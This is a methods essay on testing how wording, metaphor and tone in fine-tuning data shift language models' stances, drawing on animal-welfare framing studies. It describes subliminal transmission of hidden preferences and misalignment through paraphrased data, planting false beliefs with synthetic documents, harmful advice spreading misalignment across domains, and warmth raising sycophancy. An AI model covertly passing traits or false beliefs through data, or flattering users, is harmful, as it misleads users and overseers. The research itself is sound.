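Moral prose may have longer sentences and more formal connectives than a protocol. To test whether such features explain a result, a researcher can split both datasets by each feature and train again. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) did this for a dataset that made models misaligned and for its control, using sentence complexity, formal connectives, long words and total word count. The misalignment rate for short texts was 66.6% with the target dataset and 40.1% with the control, a gap of 26.5 points. For long texts, the rates were 70.5% and 41.8%, a gap of 28.7 points. Word count therefore explains little of the gap, though a feature outside these four could still explain the rest.

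Differences in fluency are harder to notice by reading. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025), models improved more on many tasks when the base model already found the training text easy to predict, and this mattered more than the text's average length. That evidence is correlational and concerns task performance rather than attitudes. Still, if the moral sentences read naturally and the procedural ones are stilted, the model trained on the moral set may have learned more from its text for that reason alone. Researchers can check for this by comparing the distributions of the two sets' perplexity under the untrained model. The comparison should leave out the framing words themselves, since "cruelty" is bound to be surprising in a text about ducts. It should include topic words, which produced the apparent effects in the early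 version of Brazilek and Dunn's study.

Telling the rewriter to leave everything else alone may not work. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, prompted models to play a user and switched that user's taste for risk. This also changed the user's choices between, for example, a vivid and a muted phone case. When they told the model that the user had no colour preference, the choices still shifted noticeably in 38% to 76% of test scenarios, depending on the model. When they specified a definite preference, the choices shifted in at most 3.6%. Rewriting a text differs from playing a user, but the result suggests giving the rewriter definite targets. "Two sentences, 95 to 105 tokens, third person, no list" is probably safer in both prompts than "do not change the style".

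### Traits that pass from the writing model

Two texts with the same meaning, length and layout can still carry traits of the models that wrote them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They prompted a model (the teacher) to love owls, had it produce sequences of numbers, and removed any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model (the student) on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way.

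Gisler and colleagues then tested ordinary rewriting, which is how most framing experiments get their texts. They asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to write faithful paraphrases of 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. One copy of the model, used as a teacher, had a system prompt telling it to love dolphins, while another teacher had no such prompt. A judge model discarded any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less for fidelity, and a filter removed words related to the animal. Students trained on 10,000 paraphrases from the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of the neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and between 2 and 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls, though the owl result was not statistically significant.

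In a further test, the teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal, such as a complaint that dolphins look bloated. The preference still passed to the students, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Students of the neutral teacher, which were trained on just as much text about dolphins, showed no significant change. Meaning left over in the paraphrases is therefore unlikely to explain the result, since the original sentences were negative about the animals. The significance tests account for chance in the choice of test questions, but not in training or in writing the paraphrases. However, the agreement between the two sets of sentences is some evidence that the dolphin and eagle effects are stable. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also transmitted a preference for tigers through paraphrases with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B.

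This means that in a framing experiment, a rewriter with a persona or a strong attitude could change the student through its choice of wording, regardless of the framing. The size of the risk depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transmission was strongest at intermediate adapter ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected the finding about intermediate ranks. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transmission fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. They also found that more distinct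 examples strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set did not. Subliminal learning is therefore a realistic concern for framing experiments that use small adapters and thousands of distinct texts.

Using a model from another family to write the data reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Feng and colleagues found only weak transmission between different base models when students were trained on numbers.

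The better protection is to have one model write both arms, from prompts that differ only in the words naming the framing. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), which tries to detect hidden preferences in model-written answers, reports that the same preference shows up in different vocabulary depending on which model wrote the data. It also reports that subtracting a clean baseline from the same model cancels that model's stylistic habits, which would be impossible if GPT-4.1 nano wrote the moral texts and people wrote the procedural ones. Symmetrical prompts go further than the comparison of Gisler and colleagues, whose neutral teacher had no system prompt. The output of "rewrite this in moral language" should be compared with the output of "rewrite this in procedural language", not with the untouched source, and both should use the same sampling settings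 and filters.

When the same model writes both sets, its usual habits cancel out, but the instruction to moralise may also change the words it chooses outside the moral framing. To test for this, a researcher can use a fixed template to insert the framing into text that the model wrote without any framing instruction. If training on this text has the same effect as training on the framed text the model wrote itself, hidden traces of the writer aren't needed to explain the effect.

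The system prompt used in training should also match between the two sets. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, under Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. When they tested the model with the same prompt, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves. With an empty system prompt, 12.9% did, close to the 8.9% before training. If the two arms differ in their system prompts, or the test matches only one of them, the experiment could show a large framing effect where none exists.

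### An audit of the pairs

For each item, the researcher writes a plain statement of the facts, and one model rewrites it into both versions, so that both arms contain rewritten text. If either version fails a later check, the researcher removes both. Otherwise the filter could remove moral versions more often on some topics than on others and reintroduce the content differences that rewriting was meant to prevent.

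A second model then compares the two versions. For equivalence framings, it can check whether both state the same facts. Versions that differ in emphasis will not, so it is more useful to have the model list every claim that appears in only one version and let the researcher decide whether it belongs to the framing. One judge is not enough. When Gisler and colleagues gave accepted paraphrases of the unrelated sentences to a different judge, it rejected about 2% of them. They inspected the flagged cases by hand but acknowledge that they had no human validation of fidelity.

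People should read a random sample that includes texts both judges accepted, without knowing which arm each came from. If they find no faulty pair among 200, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, but a set of 5,000 could still contain up to 75 faulty pairs.

The researcher should also compare the full distribution of lengths, separately for requests and replies, because two sets can have the same average length even if one contains a few very long texts. Comparing how often each word appears in the two sets can reveal leaks of content. Gisler and colleagues found "wave" five times in the dolphin-lover's paraphrases and once in the neutral ones, and traced the uses to innocent contexts such as sound waves. But a word-by-word comparison can miss many small differences in the same direction.

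A classifier can check for differences in length, format and style together. The researcher replaces the framing words in both versions with the same placeholder, trains a classifier on most of the pairs, and has it pick the framed version in each remaining pair. Both versions of a pair must fall on the same side of the split, or the classifier can learn the topic. With 1,000 held-out pairs, guessing would score between about 47% and 53% in 95 of 100 tests. A score of 80% means that something besides the framing words separates the two sets, and the features the classifier relies on usually show what to fix.

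A score near 50% is weaker evidence. Removing the obvious words does not necessarily remove a writer's habits. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the outputs of teachers and students and found that, even with animal names deleted, word overlap with the biased teacher was 3.2 points higher for that teacher's own student than for a control student. A student model may also pick up patterns that a small classifier misses. Fine-tuning on the versions with placeholders is the more direct test. If the two arms still behave differently, the framing words did not cause all of the difference. Since placeholders damage the text, this test also needs a comparison in which the same number of randomly chosen words are masked.

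### When matching removes the framing

Each of these controls, taken too far, can remove the difference in framing that the experiment is meant to test. Hedged writing is longer than confident writing because hedges add words. To match their lengths, the rewriter has to delete hedges or pad the confident version, perhaps with phrases that make it sound less confident. Completely matching the vocabulary of moral and procedural texts would remove the moral language, so a null result from such pairs would be little evidence about its effect.

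Automatic selection makes this worse. If a researcher generates ten versions of each pair and keeps the one whose two texts a classifier is least able to tell apart with the framing words unmasked, the selection favours pairs in which the rewriter barely applied the framing.

Before generating any data, the researcher should write down which differences are part of the framing and which only tend to accompany it. In the duct sentences, "duty" and "cruelty" are part of the framing, while bullet points and an extra clause about the building are not. Giving reasons is harder to classify, because a moral text without reasons may be only a scolding. When a difference is hard to classify, the researcher can balance the test instead of the training data, as Brazilek and Dunn did by giving both prepared answers nearly the same animal-welfare words.

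Readers can check whether the matched texts still differ in framing. Shown both complete texts in random order, they should easily identify the moral one, even though the classifier fails once the framing words are removed. If the readers are also guessing, the matching has removed too much of the framing.

When length or style is part of the framing by definition, it helps to run the experiment both with and without matching them. Suppose moral texts raise sympathy for animals by 4 points at their natural length, but by only 1 point when shortened to match the neutral texts. The 3-point difference might come from length, or from moral content that the shortening removed. Comparing the natural moral texts with neutral texts lengthened to 130 tokens helps to tell these apart. An effect of about 4 points would suggest that the shortening removed part of the framing, while an effect of about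 1 point would suggest that most of the original difference came from length.

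## Experiments that change one feature of wording

The ventilation-duct sentences come from a set of 1,000 pairs that Brazilek and Dunn built at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small research organisation that works on AI and animal welfare. The passages are about 140 characters long and cover 100 topics, including fish farming, slaughter audits and laboratory animals. Every topic has one pair for each of ten features of wording. For each feature, Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned one copy of a model on the 100 passages with the feature and another copy on the 100 without it. They did this with five seeds for each of two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and the larger Mistral-7B-v0.3, which gave 100 fine-tuned copies of each.

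### Which features shifted the models

The table summarises the duct pair for each feature. A plus means that models trained on passages with the feature favoured animals more than models trained on passages without it, and a minus means the opposite. Brackets mark effects that were not statistically significant.

| Feature | With it / without it | Llama | Mistral | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
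| Moral vocabulary | a moral duty to free the animal / a protocol for it | + | + | the reason given |
| Evaluation | an admirable rescue / a rescue within the standard time | + | (+) | praise, speed |
| Emotion words | trembling and frightened / motionless | + | (+) | the animal's condition |
| Harm intensity | bleeding and weakening / resting and unhurt | + | + | the animal's condition |
| Certainty | sensors have confirmed an animal / early data suggest one | + | (+) | the evidence |
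| Immediacy | right now / years ago | + | + | the date |
| Narrative | a crew member opened the panel, looked in and began the rescue / the panel is open and a rescue is underway | + | + | very little |
| First person | I opened the panel / the crew member opened it | none | none | who is speaking |
| Hedging | possibly an animal / an animal | − | − | the evidence |
| Concrete detail | cold steel and scraping claws / movement in the duct | − | − | sensory details |

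Nine features had a significant effect on Llama and six on Mistral. (The study's abstract gives a total of eight but then lists nine.) Brazilek and Dunn think the seven features with a plus all make the writer's position visible. Hedged passages and concrete descriptions are also about animals, but they don't make a position clear. Brazilek and Dunn therefore advise people who write about animals to assert a position instead of describing a scene. However, a plus only measures the effect relative to passages without the feature. Most of the Llama models ended up favouring animals less than the untrained model did, so for several features, the passages with the feature only reduced this preference by a smaller amount.

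### The preference score

One of the 50 test questions is whether consumers should switch from caged to cage-free eggs. Both prepared answers acknowledge that caged hens suffer, but the "aligned" one concludes that cage-free is the right choice and the "misaligned" one that the costs outweigh the moral gains. Brazilek and Dunn take the log-probability that the model gives each answer, divide it by the answer's length, and average the differences:

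$$S = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left[\frac{\log p(a_i \mid q_i)}{|a_i|} - \frac{\log p(m_i \mid q_i)}{|m_i|}\right],$$

where $q_i$ is the question, $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the aligned and misaligned answers, and the bars count tokens.

Suppose the aligned answer has 25 tokens and a log-probability of −50, and the misaligned one has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −48. The misaligned answer is more probable as a whole, but only because it is shorter. The log-probabilities per token are −2.0 and −2.4, so the item scores +0.4. If a model averages 0.40 over all items after training on assertive passages and 0.25 after training on hedged ones, the framing effect is 0.15. The average per-token probability of aligned answers, relative to misaligned ones, is then about 16% higher after assertive training than after hedged training.

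Before fine-tuning, Llama scored 0.774 and Mistral 0.594. Fine-tuning with moral vocabulary raised these to 0.891 and 0.753, the highest score for each model. On Llama, the difference between the two arms was 0.192 for certainty, 0.171 for emotion words and −0.063 for concrete detail. Both models already preferred the aligned answer on 48 of the 50 items before fine-tuning, so a count of preferred answers could have risen by at most two.

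### Two measures that failed

Brazilek and Dunn chose this score after abandoning two others. One was the perplexity measure, which mostly rewarded familiar vocabulary. A model fine-tuned on many texts about cruelty will predict any text about cruelty better, even text that defends a cruel practice.

The prepared answers largely avoid this problem because their vocabulary is closely matched. On average, the two answers to a question share about seven animal-welfare words, and their overlap (the number of words in both answers divided by the number in either) is 0.94.

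Brazilek and Dunn also abandoned a second measure, based on MAGIC, a method that estimates how much each training document influenced a model's output on a given question. It could have shown which passages mattered. But as they increased the data from 100 to 1,000 pairs, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and the largest ones changed sign between versions of the dataset. When they checked the estimates by leaving out subsets of the documents, the results were unstable across seeds.

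Their explanation is that two nearly identical sentences change the weights in nearly the same way, so the order of training matters more than the difference between them. If a method estimates the influence of two sentences as 1.00 and 0.98, each with an independent error of 0.05, the difference of 0.02 has an error of about 0.07. MAGIC worked in an earlier study by the same organisation, which compared Wikipedia edits about animal welfare with random passages on other topics. Those texts had little in common, so their influences differed much more. Fine-tuning on 100 passages at once probably succeeds where MAGIC failed because many small changes in the same direction add up.

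### Which pairs change only the wording

Few of the ten contrasts are equivalence framing, where both versions state the same facts. One pair compares a bleeding animal with an unhurt one, and another compares a trembling animal with a motionless one, so the facts differ in both. The two versions in the immediacy pair have almost the same wording, but one describes an event happening now and the other an event from years ago. The certainty and hedging pairs change the strength of the evidence. Concrete detail adds facts about what the crew member felt and heard. Evaluation adds a judgement, so it is emphasis framing, like moral vocabulary.

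Only the narrative and first-person pairs are close to equivalent, and the first-person pair had no significant effect. The evidence that wording alone can shift a model's stance therefore comes mostly from the narrative pairs. The duct pair is not perfectly equivalent, because the narrative version adds that the crew member worked "carefully". The moral-vocabulary result is still useful, since writers can choose that vocabulary and its effect was significant on both models. But the harm-intensity result may show only that models trained on reports of badly injured animals take animals' injuries more seriously, which has little to do with framing.

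Certainty and hedging are nearly the same contrast in reverse, so they offer a rough check on how far the results depend on one particular set of passages. These are the scores on Llama:

| Pairs | Assertive version | Hedged version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.688 | 0.496 | 0.192 |
| Hedging | 0.805 | 0.663 | 0.142 |

The difference between assertive and hedged passages is fairly similar in the certainty pairs and the hedging pairs, which makes the effect more credible. But the two assertive sets differ from each other by 0.117 and the two hedged sets by 0.167, about as much as assertion and hedging differ within a set, so something else about the passages matters as much as the feature under test. If Brazilek and Dunn had compared the assertive passages from the certainty pairs with the hedged passages from the hedging pairs, they would have found a difference of only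 0.025. Because both sets of pairs contrast assertion with hedging, the nine significant features on Llama are not nine independent findings.

### A stance or a taste for assertive sentences

Two answers with matched vocabulary can still differ in sentence structure. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the aligned answers are slightly more declarative and that the misaligned ones contain more concessions. In the item on octopus farming, for example, the aligned answer calls octopuses "highly sentient", describes the harm as "severe" and concludes that farming them is unethical. The misaligned answer omits both intensifiers and contrasts two points with "but". The items on hens and primates follow the same pattern.

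This is a serious problem for the features that change how assertive a passage is. A model trained on flat assertions may find flat assertions more probable, and the flat assertions in this test usually favour the animal. This could also explain the results for hedging, certainty and perhaps harm intensity, since a model would learn words like "severe" from passages about bleeding animals. It explains the results for moral vocabulary less well, because both statements in that feature's duct pair are equally firm. The size of the effects can't by itself rule out an effect of syntax, although Brazilek and Dunn argue that they are large enough to suggest a real change of stance.

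Small changes of wording affect confidence scores based on likelihood, sometimes in unexpected directions. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) inserted words such as "possibly" and "certainly" into factual statements before scoring them by likelihood. For two of Google's Gemma models, adding "certainly" made the scores less overconfident.

The most useful fix would be to swap the sentence structures of the aligned and misaligned answers in half of the items. The aligned answer could say that cage-free eggs cost more but that the hens' suffering outweighs this, and the misaligned answer could state flatly that cages are justified. Models trained on assertive passages would have learned a stance if they still preferred the aligned answer, and a style if they switched to the misaligned one.

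Another check is whether training has made an answer more probable regardless of the question. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten chat models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable. They then used almost the same length-normalised score to determine which of six prepared replies each model chose in new situations. After training, Llama-3.1-8B chose the trained belief 22.0 points more often on kinds of question that the training had not covered. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral lead-in, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the trained belief.

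The training, then, mostly made certain replies more probable whatever the situation. That could be a habit of phrasing or, as Wu and colleagues read it, a general belief that doesn't depend on the situation. The subtraction can't separate these explanations, but applying it to the animal items would show how much of the effect depends on the question.

### From probabilities to behaviour

A model's preference between two prepared answers is weak evidence of what it would write. An answer with a log-probability of −50 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², so the model will practically never produce it. Training can make one such answer much more probable than another without changing any answer users would see. A higher probability also doesn't imply a better answer. In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), the average log-probability of models' answers often rose during fine-tuning while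 the quality of the answers fell.

Wu and colleagues therefore followed their score with tests of behaviour, whose outcomes they predicted in advance. Across five sets of models, those trained to sound incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions more often than those trained to sound capable, by 6.8 to 15.8 points. Without that option, both kinds answered about the same number of questions correctly. But several other predictions failed. Some measures, such as confidence, changed with the general positivity of the training text rather than the specific belief, and models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions more often, not less often as predicted. The training texts differed in content rather than framing, but the results suggest that a shift in log-probability is a poor predictor of which behaviours will change.

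A behavioural test for the animal study already exists. The study's 50 items are adapted from ANIMA, a benchmark that Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) describe in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. In the original benchmark, a model writes its own answer to each of 26 questions, and a judge model grades the reasoning on up to 13 ethical dimensions. Using it would require models that answer questions reliably, which the study's base models do not.

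### Warm and cold answers

A larger experiment on tone did grade the models' answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies. The probability of a wrong answer to factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points compared with the original models. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'.

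To isolate the effect of warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals to 13 below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the test conditions. The warm models also wrote shorter answers than the originals, but their error rates were still 6.99 percentage points higher after adjusting for length.

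This is a better pair than most because both arms went through a rewriter. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and an instruction to be direct may itself encourage a model to correct the user. They also had to use a lower learning rate for GPT-4o's cold arm, so its two arms differ in how strongly they were trained.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on the original replies and, separately, on warm rewrites. Training on the original replies also made the models worse, often by at least as much as training on the warm rewrites. On mathematics problems, for example, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 39% correct to 25% after training on the original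 replies, but scored 41% after training on the warm rewrites. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long conversations in training and short factual questions in the test.

On the four question sets that both studies used, Shi and colleagues' warm models scored higher than their neutral models in seven of twelve comparisons and lower in four. These results don't suggest that warmth generally lowers scores. But the neutral models were trained on ChatGPT's original replies and the warm models on rewritten ones, and a capable rewriter may have improved the replies while making them warmer. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of two of the question sets, which gave the warm models less opportunity to soften a correction or agree with a mistaken user.

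The cold arm is therefore still the stronger evidence that tone can affect accuracy, but it doesn't show whether warmth lowers accuracy or coldness raises it. A third arm, in which the same rewriter rephrases every reply in a neutral tone, would distinguish the two.

### First person and authority

The lack of a first-person effect in the animal study fits with another experiment by Wu and colleagues. They presented the same reactions in four ways: as the model's own replies in a conversation, as the thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in the model's own thought record, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. In Llama-3.1-8B the trained belief spread by 22.0 points with the replies, 16.5 with Sam's thoughts, 13.8 with the thought record and 11.2 with the worksheet, and two other models showed the same order. The thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts, even though the record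 was the model's own. Wu and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether the model produces the text as its own reply, not on the text's grammatical person. The four presentations also differ in format, so the exact ranking may not mean much. Still, the result suggests that replacing "the crew member" with "I" did nothing because Brazilek and Dunn trained base models on isolated passages, where "I" is just another narrator.

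Experimenters can also vary authority by editing a few words. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, and had Anthropic's model Claude revise the documents with as few changes as possible. The models believed the false facts just as strongly whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, fictional or missing. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat, mainly on a test written in technical language. As with the animal items, the style of the test may favour one training set.

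The same work gives some independent support to the advice to assert claims. When Claude revised a set of poor documents to state the false fact more clearly and directly, belief in it rose substantially. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. The clearer versions also added content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of certainty.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh took almost the opposite approach to the one that Brazilek and Dunn recommend. Their synthetic documents described institutions that considered animal welfare and got better results, and claimed that helpful AI systems naturally develop empathy, but never told the reader to care about animals. A model trained on about 3,000 of these documents scored 77% on ANIMA, compared with 40% for one trained on question-and-answer pairs. A large effect therefore doesn't require explicit moral language, at least with far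 more text than 100 short passages. They didn't test the same documents rewritten in moral language, so it is unknown whether that would have worked better.

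## Experiments on metaphor

In the best-known experiment on metaphor and reasoning, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave 485 students a short report on crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of the virus group. The rest of each group proposed social reform. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

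Changing a single word in a crime report affected how often readers proposed enforcement. When the first sentence called crime a "beast", 71% proposed it, compared with 54% when the only difference was that the sentence called crime a "virus". The words had this effect only when they described crime. Readers who first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus", and then read the report without the metaphor, proposed enforcement about equally often (64% and 65%). The metaphor also affected which issue readers chose to investigate further when it opened the report, but not when the same sentence came at the end.

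### The dispute over the crime text

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that the one-word version contained other metaphors, such as the city's "defense systems have weakened", which suits both a beast and a virus. They wrote a version without these supporting metaphors and added a literal version, in which crime is a "problem". In four experiments with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, they found no effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting ones. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording. The first three experiments each had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so the fourth was much larger.

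Their participants ranked five policies, taken from Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*. One of the five was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. The 2013 study counted this as enforcement because 35 raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). In their reply to Steen and colleagues, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, asked 242 new raters, who placed it at 37. They then pooled part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, 876 people in all. The result depends entirely on how that option counts:

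| Neighbourhood watch counts as | Beast group choosing enforcement | Virus group choosing enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| enforcement (older ratings) | 54% | 61% |
| reform (newer ratings) | 34% | 30% |

The newer ratings are the better guide to what these participants meant, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky recoded the answers after Steen and colleagues had published theirs. Their stronger evidence is a further experiment in which 521 people chose between police patrols and education reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group (p = 0.039). *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) is less decisive. With 115 people, the effect was significant on a one-tailed test that left out answers mixing both kinds of measure, about a quarter of the total. It was not significant when they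 counted those answers as the original study had. The metaphor probably has an effect, but the later English-language data put it at 4 to 8 percentage points instead of 17 or 18.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also question whether the literal arm is neutral. On a 100-point scale, raters put the severity of crime at 80 when it was called a beast, 78 when it was called a virus and only 58 when it was called a problem. Calling it a "horrific problem" raised the rating to 81, but raters found that phrase far more conventional than either metaphor. Replacing "beast" with "problem" therefore changes how severe the crime seems and how conventional the language is, as well as removing the metaphor. "Beast" and "virus" are much more closely matched.

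### Poems before harmful advice

In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) studied metaphors in training data. They wanted to explain why a model trained on harmful medical advice also gives harmful advice in other domains, such as computer security. They suspected that metaphors help the harmful behaviour spread, because a metaphor describes one domain in terms of another. Their example is "bypass", which literally means going around an obstacle and can appear in both medical and security advice.

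They first trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 42,700 ordinary poems. Then they fine-tuned them on harmful advice that looks innocuous, medical for Qwen and legal for DeepSeek. A grader model scored the harm in the models' reasoning on other subjects from 1 to 5, and Hu and colleagues counted the top two levels as misaligned. They also used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. For DeepSeek, they added an arm trained on the same poems with the detected metaphors blanked out. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

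| Model and test | No poems | Poems without metaphors | Full poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, security | 24.5 | – | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, legal | 23.8 | – | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 13.5 | – | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, security | 7.0 | 12.9 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, medical | 24.4 | 28.5 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, TruthfulQA | 34.5 | – | 49.5 |

The increases are large, but the models in the first column had no extra training. Long training on raw text might weaken a model's earlier training as an assistant, even if the text isn't poetry. Poems also have line breaks, unusual vocabulary and frequent references to death. Training on poetry can also change a model's abilities. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on poems improved the interpretation of idioms. An arm trained on the same amount of literal prose, ideally prose paraphrases of the same poems,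 would show how much of the increase comes from further training alone.

Full poems raised misalignment by 9.4 points on security questions and by the same amount on medical ones. With the detected metaphors blanked out, the poems still raised it by 5.9 and 4.1 points respectively, so something other than those metaphors accounts for roughly half of the effect. The metaphors might have added the remaining 3.5 and 5.3 points. If each rate comes from 300 questions, as in the main comparison, these differences have standard errors of about 2.9 and 3.8 points, so neither is clearly distinguishable from zero. No arm blanked out random words in the poems, so even these differences could reflect the loss of text.

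### Masking metaphors in harmful advice

The second intervention has such an arm. Hu and colleagues took about 19,000 harmful medical answers, in which their detector found 49,772 metaphors, or between two and three per answer. They masked all of these in one copy of the data. In the other, they masked the same number of tokens at random. The standard errors in this table allow only for chance in the choice of questions, and follow from the published rates and the number of questions (assumed to be 400 for Qwen3-8B):

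| Model and test | Random mask | Metaphor mask | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, security | 47.1% | 28.8% | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, legal | 28.0% | 19.3% | 8.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 18.3% | 15.7% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, security | 37.0% | 35.2% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, legal | 47.0% | 44.2% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 46.0% | 4.8 | 3.2 |
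| Qwen3-8B, legal | 13.3% | 10.7% | 2.6 | 2.3 |

All seven differences are in the same direction, but only two are more than twice their standard error, and both come from Qwen3-32B. Hu and colleagues do not report repeating the training with different seeds. The 18.3-point gap is probably too large to come from chance in training alone. The 8.7-point legal gap could more easily be due to chance, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos got a spread of 7.7 points from three seeds on a different task.

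The more basic problem is that a random mask may remove less of the meaning than a metaphor mask does. In the invented sentence "Push through the dizziness and your body will adjust", masking the metaphor "push through" hides what the advice is. A random mask might remove "the" and "and", which anyone can fill in. The model in the metaphor-mask arm may therefore have seen less of the harmful advice, which would make it less harmful for reasons unrelated to metaphor. Metaphors can also be several words long, so masking one random token for each metaphor would leave more text in the random arm. A fairer control would mask literal phrases of the same length and word class that are equally hard for the model to predict from the rest of the sentence.

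The two arms' results on medical questions would also help, but Hu and colleagues report only the other domains. If metaphors only help harmful behaviour to spread, both arms should be about equally harmful in medicine, where they were trained. If metaphor masking removed the harmful content, the metaphor-mask arm should be less harmful there too.

Hu and colleagues do have some indirect evidence from inside the model. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, they picked out seven features associated with misalignment. Three of these, including one for evading detection or controls, were active in harmful answers both inside and outside medicine. Training with metaphors masked raised these three less than training with random masks did, while the other four rose by about as much or more. If masking metaphors had simply made the model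 learn less overall, all seven should have risen less. This supports their account, although it comes from very few features and, as far as they report, one run per arm.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* suggests another possible explanation for the same pattern. It found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Masking content words could move the medical data further from security questions than masking "the" and "and" does. Anyone repeating the experiment could measure this distance for both masked datasets before training.

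It is also unclear whether the control was masked. Hu and colleagues separately report that misalignment on security questions rises with longer training on the medical data, from 24.5% after 10 epochs (passes through the data) to 47.1% after 20. These match the rates of the no-poetry model trained on unmasked answers and the random-mask model, respectively. This may be a coincidence, or one figure may have been used for two different datasets. A separate unmasked arm would settle the question and show what random masking does by itself.

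### One model in three roles

Qwen3-32B found the metaphors, graded the answers and was the main model tested. The grading is the smaller worry, because Hu and colleagues checked it by hand. In their tables, which cover 100 samples from each arm, the model placed 54 random-mask samples and 42 metaphor-mask samples in the top two levels of harm, while human annotators placed 66 and 37 there. The gap was 29 points by the annotators' grades and 12 by the model's, so the model's grades, if anything, understated the difference. Hu and colleagues don't mention whether the annotators knew which arm a sample came from.

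The metaphor detection is a bigger problem. On a standard set of texts in which people had marked the metaphors, 49% of the words the detector flagged were metaphors, and it found 45% of the metaphors present. If it did equally well on the medical answers, about 25,000 of the 49,772 masks covered words that weren't metaphors, and about 30,000 metaphors stayed in the data. As Hu and colleagues point out, missed metaphors should make the measured effect smaller. But wrongly flagged words can bias it in either direction. A model asked to find metaphors may flag vivid or forceful wording generally, and that wording may be what makes harmful advice persuasive.

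Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models may be more sensitive to metaphor, because the effects were smaller in the two 8B models. The choice of detector could also explain this difference. Qwen3-32B, the only model with a clear effect, was also used to choose the words to mask, and those could be the words that affect it most. Repeating the experiment with a detector from another family would help to separate the two explanations.

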